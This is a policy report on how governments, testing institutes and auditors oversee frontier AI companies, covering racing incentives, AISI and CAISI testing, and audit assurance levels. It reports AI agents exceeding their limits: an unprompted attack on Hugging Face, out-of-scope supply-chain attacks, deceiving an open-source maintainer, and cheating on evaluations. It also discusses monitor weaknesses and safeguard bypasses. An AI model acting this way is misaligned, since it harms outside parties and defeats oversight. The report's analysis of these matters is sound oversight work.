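# What governments, regulators, funders and researchers must do well for AI to be developed safely

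## Why AI companies cannot secure a good outcome alone

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model rather than write it line by line. During training, computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on vast amounts of text, images and practice tasks. The trained model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about virology. Increasingly, developers run it as an agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools such as a web browser, with little human help. No official definition marks where the frontier begins. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led from Beijing and Cambridge, defines it by what systems can do and sets no threshold for size or computing power, because the boundary moves with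 the technology.

A few companies, often called AI labs although most are now large businesses, train these models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States and Britain, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. They decide how to train a model, which tests to run on it, what safeguards to add and when to release it. A careful company can do a lot with those decisions, but it still needs outside help. Being careful puts it at a disadvantage against less careful competitors. Much of the harm from a bad model falls on people who neither own the company nor buy from it. And a company that judges its own model has an interest in finding it safe.

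### The race between companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

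The evaluators are the only part of the plan that one company can carry out alone, and Anthropic committed to them at once. The rest is a request for outside help. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. He called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes this passage in order to attack it.

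His rivals mostly agreed. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk, who leads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saw a "right path forward". He tied it to his own plan for a standards body that would test models before release and might one day coordinate a slowdown.

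*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others. The paper also paraphrases the statements above as an admission that none of the companies can slow down alone, which is too strong if taken literally, because OpenAI had just paused training on its most capable model for a little over two weeks. The plainest first-hand account is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

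A simple game shows where the pressure to rush comes from. Two companies, A and B, each choose to be careful or to rush. The invented numbers represent how well each company does, and only their order matters for the first result.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by rushing, and the same holds for B. So both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither side is greedy or stupid, and promising each other beforehand to be careful doesn't help, because a promise doesn't change the numbers in the table.

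Now suppose that any company that rushes has a probability *p* of receiving a penalty of 2 from an outside authority. Against a careful rival, rushing is then worth 4 − 2*p* on average, and being careful is worth 3. Against a rushing rival, rushing is worth 1 − 2*p* on average, and being careful is worth 0. In both cases, being careful is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. For example, rushing against a careful rival is worth 3.2 when *p* is 0.4, so the company rushes, but only 2.8 when *p* is 0.6, so it is careful.

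A penalty deters rushing only if its size multiplied by the chance that it is imposed exceeds the gain from rushing. If the gain is 1, a penalty of 10 works at any probability above one tenth, while a penalty of less than 1 never works. The probability is harder to raise than it looks, because somebody has to notice the rushing and then somebody has to act on it. If each of these happens 70% of the time, the penalty is imposed only 49% of the time, and a penalty of 2 would still leave both companies rushing.

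The gain from rushing isn't fixed either. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company with commitments that large has to earn the money back. If the payoff from rushing while a rival is careful were 6 instead of 4, a penalty of 2 would not deter rushing in that case, even if the penalty were certain.

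The game is a simplification, since real companies choose repeatedly, there are more than two of them, and they may fear a disaster themselves. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a richer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the outcome of a two-player race depends on the gap in capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one of its four outcomes, both players would prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. The simpler game has the same result if a company that rushes alone gets only 2, for example because it expects to lose control of its own model. Each company then does best by matching the other's choice, and good verification might be enough to keep both careful without any penalty.

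Some of what companies say fits this milder version of the game, but their actions fit it less well. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that Anthropic has raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. But the technology critic Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. It would be imprudent to design institutions as if the milder game were the real one.

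One private solution is a written agreement between the companies, but US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict output together, is an obstacle. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could look like such a restriction and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) finds that people inside the companies worry that working with rivals on safety will draw the attention of antitrust regulators. Altman replied to Amodei that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a law to begin. He is probably right about shared safety practices, but limits on speed are a harder case, and a limit that nobody enforces doesn't change the companies' incentives. There is also good reason for antitrust scrutiny. The American Conservative complains that heavy rules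 would protect incumbents against newcomers, and companies that wrote their own slowdown agreement would be well placed to give themselves that protection.

The other way out is what Amodei calls a race to the top. In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the game, this makes care more profitable, but it would have to close the whole gap of 1 to change anyone's choice. Amodei doesn't rely on it. He calls the race to the bottom "very real", and in the same essay he proposes legislation with required risk assessments, audits and speed limits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that a company has to stay near the front to improve other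 companies' safety practices, and that this pushes them to go faster too.

### Harm to outsiders, and companies as their own judges

Even if the companies found a way to bind each other, they would agree on whatever was best for them, and the table above doesn't include the effects on anyone else. Suppose the numbers were different, and rushing together earned each company 5 but left the public 20 worse off. Both companies would sign an agreement to rush. Economists call harm that falls on people other than those who cause it an externality.

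Hugging Face had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. Amodei concedes that the damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's fear, and no published calculation supports it. But no company would bear more than a fraction of such a loss, so none has a commercial reason to spend as much on preventing it as prevention would be worth to everyone. Laws and liability exist to make companies account for the losses that would fall on others.

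Companies also know the most about their own models, so it makes sense for them to test first, but others should do the final testing. The standard warning comes from aviation, where Boeing hid the limitations of the 737 MAX under pressure to catch up with its rival Airbus, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The regulator had let the manufacturer check its own aircraft, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, and two crashes killed 346 people. Self-testing can fail even when a company is honest, because a team with a release date to meet can persuade itself that an odd result is a fault in the test.

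External evaluators can raise the chance that someone notices a violation, but they don't impose penalties. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that they work without uniform rules, in a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess and with possible conflicts of interest. In late September 2026, executives of six technology firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document that promises work with an external auditor or evaluator, but the promise is voluntary. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties.

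### Who holds which task

According to the World Internet Conference's study, each party's responsibility should depend on how much control it actually has over a system, what information it can access and how well it can respond. On that principle, the work outside the companies divides roughly as follows.

| Task | Who holds it | What it adds to a company's own efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for the state | Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became CAISSI in autumn 2026 | Testers with no product to sell, and secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks |
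| Checking a company's controls and safety claims | External evaluators and auditors, such as the non-profit METR | A second opinion from inside the company's own systems |
| Writing technical standards | Standards bodies, with experts from industry, government and universities | A common measure of what "careful" means |
| Passing laws | National parliaments, US states, the European Union | Duties that bind unwilling companies too |
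| Enforcing the rules | Regulators, prosecutors, courts | A penalty that a company expects to pay |
| Paying for safety work | Governments, charitable foundations, companies | Money for work that no firm can sell |
| Independent research | Universities, non-profit institutes | Findings that a company cannot hold back |
| Dealing with other countries | Governments, United Nations bodies | Reach beyond one country's borders |
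| Responding to incidents | The company first, then public authorities and the firms affected | Warnings for everyone who runs similar systems |

These tasks overlap. Under the framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for instance, an independent evaluator publishes a review of a company's risk reports, while governments and industry together set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. A single review therefore depends on the company, the evaluator, governments and the wider industry each doing their part.

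MIT's *AI Governance Map* offers another way to divide the work, by role. Proposers draft a rule, targets must comply with it, enforcers oversee compliance, and monitors track whether the rule has any effect. The MIT researchers used a language model to identify these roles in about 1,000 governance documents from AGORA, a collection maintained by a research group at Georgetown University. They found that the model tends to overstate what the documents cover. Most of the documents are in English and come from the US federal government, so the map is a guide to what official US texts provide for, but a weak guide to what happens elsewhere. Even a correct classification doesn't show whether the enforcer named in a document actually enforces the rule.

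The roles are useful for finding gaps. In Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, for example, Anthropic is both the proposer and the target, and the evaluators are the monitors. There is no enforcer, so the company could narrow the evaluators' access without breaching any legal obligation the commitment created.

Many countries also have gaps. The World Internet Conference's study assessed 24 of them using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study cautions against reading the sample as a ranking, and it excludes military uses. The pattern is still plausible, because a government can set up an office faster than it can build the capacity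 to test a frontier model.

### Four conditions for saying no

An institution can be formally responsible for a task but unable to do it. In an October 2026 preprint, Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control involved in stopping a dangerous decision. Technical control means that someone can monitor the system and shut it down. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so.

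Information means the institution can see the problem. Someone who reads only a company's public summary sees what the company chose to include.

Outside overseers need the authority to act on what they see, and they must be willing to use it. The Swiss financial supervisor had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. AI evaluators have even less authority. According to one preprint, outsiders at most AI companies today can ask questions, give warnings or publish findings, but they cannot stop anything.

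A reviewer's independence depends on who pays it and who can dismiss it. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and both firms later collapsed. NASA is stricter about software that astronauts' lives depend on. A separate team checks it, with managers and a budget independent of the developers'.

A check has to finish in time to change the outcome. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026. Even with full access, they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, about two months later.

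In the game, information raises the chance that somebody notices a company rushing, and independence raises the chance that somebody then acts. Authority determines the size of the penalty, and time determines whether the penalty comes before the model is released. A serious weakness in any of these four conditions can push the expected penalty below what a company gains by rushing, so strength in the other three can't simply make up for it.

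Any institution can claim all four, so the preprint also requires a proper answer to include a named person who is responsible for the decision, a date from which the arrangement applies, a number that others can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. An honest statement that no such stop exists also counts. "Our safety board reviews every release" includes none of these. In an invented example, a passing answer would name the official who has been able to halt a release since 1 March and report that she reviewed 40 decisions and changed 6 after a challenge. It would also admit that she has never halted anything, but add that an outside observer watched a drill in June.

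This is one proposal among several. Others from the same weeks include Amodei's plan, a draft code of conduct for Microsoft's models, a list of options from a United Nations scientific panel and an AI strategy for Europe. Musk has also suggested that rivals review each other's models before release. The four conditions are a more practical yardstick than these because they don't presuppose a particular law or agency. One can put them to a ministry, a regulator, a charity or an auditor in the same words, and a journalist can check the answers. The proposal traces the conditions to older work on regulation and accountability. It also treats accountability as a further condition, and time as a limit on all the others.

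The paper warrants some caution because it is a preprint, three of its four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends, and the authors chose its fifty historical precedents, from the football referee to quarantine, themselves. They acknowledge that none of the theory proves their measures will work. The measures also depend on technical control, so an official who meets all four conditions still cannot stop a system that engineers have no means of shutting down.

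## Testing frontier models from inside government

Two offices do most of the publicly known government testing of frontier models. Britain set up AISI in 2023, arguing that no government could make good policy on AI without understanding it better. The science ministry employed one AI researcher when AISI's first chair arrived in June 2023, and less than a year later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. The American office began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. It developed without formal authorisation from Congress, as FedScoop points out.

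The job of both offices is to find out what a model can do and tell the people who need to know, but neither can order a company to do anything.

### Getting hold of the model

Government testers need access to a model before its public release, and in the US and UK companies provide it voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a successful example. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, which gave it time to learn how the product was built. It later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. The flaws looked useless to an attacker at first, but CAISI's team combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

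Voluntary access is quick to arrange. AISI was testing unreleased models by February 2024, months after its founding, without waiting for a law. Companies may also share more with a tester they trust, including versions of a model with the safety filters removed. But because access is voluntary, a company in a hurry can offer a few days instead of a few weeks, and it may give less access next time to a tester that embarrasses it. Outside evaluators in general tend to get limited access, little technical information and little time.

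A law could require a company to give government testers access to its model, but it couldn't easily make the company helpful. Engineers who hand over a model and answer no questions might still comply with the letter of the law. The best arrangement is probably a legal right to access that testers rarely need to use, with companies cooperating voluntarily on the details.

AISI also tests models from companies that answer mainly to another government. WAM (2026) reported that Britain's AI minister confirmed in October 2026 that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". That wording suggests the US government has some influence over what AISI sees, though the minister gave no details.

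### Choosing what to test

AISI can't test every model, so it has concentrated on those likely to match or beat the best existing ones. Its tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act autonomously, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. A government tester has an advantage with weapons in particular, because it can use secret knowledge about which steps are difficult.

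Some tests stop being informative as models improve. AISI has private sets of biology and chemistry questions, and puts the expert baseline at 38% for biology and 48% for chemistry. In 2024 it tested the first model to beat people with PhDs on the biology set, and models have since moved far ahead of them. AISI therefore has to measure whether a model can help someone do something difficult, which takes longer than testing whether it can answer questions.

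Government testers also choose between closed models, which people can use only through the company, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Testers need no permission to examine open-weight models, and nobody can recall one after release. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. If that gap holds, testing a closed model today gives roughly half a year's warning of what people will be able to do with open-weight models, whose safeguards they can remove themselves.

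### Running the tests, with safeguards on and off

Companies protect their models with safeguards, including classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. Tests with the safeguards on measure what an ordinary user could get the model to do. Raconteur reported that AISI had tried 1.8 million times to break the safeguards of 22 unnamed models and had found ways around them in every one. Tests with the safeguards off measure what the model could do for someone who had defeated them or stolen the weights. A government needs both results, because the first alone could make a dangerous model with good safeguards look harmless, and the second alone would overstate the danger from the product on sale.

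AISI's cyber tests show how much work it takes to test frontier models. The simplest are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. These challenges test skills in isolation, but a real attack combines many skills, so AISI built a simulated company network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

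AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

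The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, the newer version would still get six or more of those successes about 18% of the time by luck. Solving a range that the older version had failed to solve is better evidence. AISI also cautions that these networks had no active defenders, and that setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model.

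So AISI built something harder. It spent five months on Zero Energy, a network with better defences and no deliberately planted route in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models had to recover a reusable login credential belonging to the administrator of the network's research section, and they got no hints. On 1 December AISI announced the results:

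| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These results are much less likely to be luck. A model with a true success rate below 78% would solve 12 out of 12 less than 5% of the time. But the results don't show that the models could break into any company they targeted. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats: the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, one standard Windows protection didn't run, and the network was small, with no cloud services. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems directly from the start. However, AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

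Governments can also test whether a model stays within the limits its users set. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI put it in a simulated security exercise with its cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise's scope, which involves planting malicious code in software that others will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked before acting, got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as permission.

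OpenAI's system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards, rates Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings could be right, since a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse in a cyberattack exercise. Either model might also have acted differently because it detected the simulation. But a minister who had read only the system card would have expected Astra to be safer in the cyberattack exercise too. This is a good reason to have a second tester who chooses different tests.

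### When the tester causes an incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. About one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, although one agent took most of the actions during one long effort.

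That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, made up several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the activity had started on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had opened the internet so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the companies' cyber filters. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, and the instructions didn't forbid the agents from deceiving people. AISI concedes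 that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. A week before the alert, AISI had published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

Testing only with safeguards on to avoid the problem would have taught AISI less about what the models do without them. But a tester can turn a model's filters off and still tightly restrict what the model can reach. AISI now has to justify internet access case by case, and it planned an outside review by METR. The Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI ran Zero Energy offline and monitored the models' actions separately. The router mistake shows that AISI still makes errors in setting up its tests, but this time the consequences stayed inside a closed network.

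### Telling the company and the government

A company needs the technical details of a flaw to fix it. Ministers need someone they will listen to who can explain what the flaw means for hospitals, banks and power stations.

AISI is well connected in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. On the day AISI announced the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the range's design, responded by telling British organisations to reassess their defences and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

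CAISI has had less success. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's then lead, Chris Fall, was briefed on the capabilities of Anthropic's models before the administration restricted them in 2026, and that his office seems to have tested one of them days earlier. The tests apparently had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. Transformer also notes that recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is a rough measure, since companies choose what to include and some findings may be secret. The ChatGPT Agent case shows that CAISI can find serious flaws when it gets the chance.

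Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to another department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning about a profitable product. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and national security expertise, and the Pentagon knows about military uses. But security departments keep more secrets. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, worries that treating model safety as a national security matter draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Britain has found a reasonable compromise by keeping AISI in a civil ministry while recruiting from the intelligence services. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in 2025.

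### Deciding what to publish

Secrecy has some advantages. A detailed account of an attack can help attackers, and companies may share less with testers if they expect every weakness to be published. According to Raconteur, AISI early on tested many models without naming them and published only two detailed evaluations. It now regularly names models and gives success rates, costs and caveats.

Publishing what testers find lets other researchers look for mistakes and gives organisations time to prepare. It also lets the public compare the findings with what ministers did about them, which may be the most important reason to publish. A sensible compromise is to publish the results and the limits of the test but keep working attack methods confidential.

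Test results can still become public months after a model is released. GPT-6 Astra launched in September, and the public heard about its performance on Zero Energy in December. Companies and ministers may have known sooner, but until then nobody else could use the result to judge the decision to release the model.

### The money

Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's at about one-eighth of AISI's. The ratios differ because only Transformer's includes a loan to CAISI. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the year, and a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings the year's total to $15 million.

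AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint. At about $1.33 to the pound, that is $88 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million. So Transformer counted the loan and Associated Press didn't, and "one-eighth" is slightly too high. Mint also reports that AISI received £240 million in 2025. This is probably a total for several years rather than an extra annual sum, since it would last between three and four years at £66 million a year.

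The funding gap will probably widen. HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026). The announcement gives no period for this money, although it does for some other items. If AISI received it evenly over three years, its budget would rise to about £106 million a year, roughly 14 times what Congress gives the American centre. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the wider package to the year's security incidents.

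| | AISI (UK) | CAISI, now CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| **Money per year** | About £66m, plus a share of the new £120m | $10m, or about $15m with the loan |
| **Staff** | More than three times as many | Small, but with highly regarded experts |
| **Access to models** | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| **Publication** | Regular, with named models | Stopped in June 2026 |
| **Influence** | Close ties to the prime minister and the cyber agency | Little say in the largest decisions of 2026 |

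Mint calls AISI the world's best-funded agency of its kind. Australia and Canada have similar institutes, and AISI has agreed to share research findings with the Australian one. An international network connects such institutes, but few countries could replace AISI's testing with their own.

The American funding shortfall matters most for hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that people with the right skills can easily earn more in industry. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes him supporting more money for the centre. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, thinks it will need close to $100 million a year.

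### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. His replacement resigned after a few months. In May the Commerce Department took a description of the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft off its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

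The centre went on testing. In July AISI published on its website a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But outsiders could no longer tell whether the centre had found no problems in American models or had found some and not disclosed them. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the head of NIST was running it on an acting basis. Two former officials told Associated Press anonymously that its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

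Critics fear that officials there could soften or hide findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think a closer link could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view has merit, because the people around the president made the big decisions about AI in 2026, and the people who had tested the models had little influence on them. AISI's closeness to the prime minister seems to have helped it, but AISI also publishes, so outsiders can notice if ministers ignore it. If the centre reports informally and doesn't publish, outsiders have no such check, and the next chief of staff could easily end the arrangement.

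A law would be harder to undo. Obernolte and four colleagues introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, on 18 June (U.S. Congress, 2026), and the House science committee approved it unanimously later that month. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, 2026), but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte proposed $100 million in committee but withdrew the amendment. Transformer's sources say a House rule capped the figure at $20 million.

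The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the centre a legal basis within NIST, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation, but only for five years after the bill became law. The centre could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal federal pay rules. Its director would have a seat in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These provisions would give the centre a public legal right to much of what supporters hope to gain from the informal link.

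The bill would leave testing voluntary and give the director no power to regulate. If a company gave the centre information about an activity, no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the activity. This protection might encourage companies to be frank, but it could also prevent a regulator from acting on the best evidence of a danger. It is unclear whether the protection would cover the results of the centre's own tests on a model lent by a company. The bill also leaves publication up to the director, so a future administration could prevent it simply by appointing a director who opposed it.

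## Checking companies through independent evaluators and auditors

Government testers mostly examine models, but how dangerous a model is also depends on the company that runs it: who can copy the weights, whether anyone monitors the agents working inside the company, and who can delay a release after a warning. Most outsiders who look into these questions work for private organisations, including Apollo Research and the non-profits METR and Transluce. Like government testers, they depend on the company for access.

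### Three jobs

Suppose a company says its new model can safely write the company's own code because the model can't plant a hidden flaw and monitoring software would catch it if it tried. One outsider could test whether the model can plant such a flaw. Another could audit whether the monitoring exists and works as described. A third could review the whole argument and might notice that the monitoring covers only four of the company's five coding tools.

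One success under fair conditions shows that a model can do something, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. OpenAI points out that a modern model's performance also depends on the tools, budget and software around it, and recommends that a test report state which claim the set-up was designed to test. Testing the model, however well, does not check the company's monitoring.

An audit can show that a control fails. METR lists two examples from 2026. In the first, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In the second, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to do the same at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a weakness that could have let hundreds of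 an agent's actions go unmonitored. If they had found nothing, OpenAI would have known only that its monitoring withstood two people for three weeks, whereas an agent can try far more often.

Reviewing a company's argument is like refereeing a scientific paper. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (METR, 2026), published in May 2026, assesses one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. It says that the reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, and that Anthropic's argument relies substantially on evidence the public can't see, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs that research is speeding up. A reviewer can find a gap in the reasoning or a conclusion too strong for its evidence, and METR expected Anthropic to change the report. But a reviewer who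 accepts the company's measurements without checking them can't establish that they are right.

### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining these jobs. An auditor would use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. The auditor would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

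They define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's result. At level 1, the best that auditors do today, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At levels 3 and 4, the auditor takes even less for granted, but it can rule out that the company has deceived it about something important only at level 4.

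Audits at levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a company that lies skilfully could get the same clean report today as an honest one. The report is still useful, because most failures probably come from haste and error rather than lies. But a minister or an insurer who reads "independently audited" should ask at which level the audit was done.

The report can also go out of date in days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of those conditions is no longer met.

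Several of the authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they stand to gain from the idea. But they also recommend a body to discipline auditors, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

### Who pays, what the auditor sees, and who has to act

The simplest arrangement is for the company to choose and pay its auditor, as Enron did. METR avoids only the conflict of interest that comes from payment. Its *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies provide access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. Donors can evidently fund this work instead, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

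An evaluator that refuses fees can still lose its access if it embarrasses the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also suggest waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. A stronger remedy would be for a public body to assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund that every company contributes to. But there are few qualified auditors to put on the list.

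Companies have a legitimate reason to limit what auditors see, because an auditor's staff may learn one company's secrets and later work with its rivals. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Even so, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. Examining several companies at once also means that a company that refuses has to explain why its rivals could agree.

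The same report shows an easy way to handle secrets in publication. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This tells readers whether the evidence they can't see would have changed those conclusions. The terms were worse for the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, where OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose independently what OpenAI had removed.

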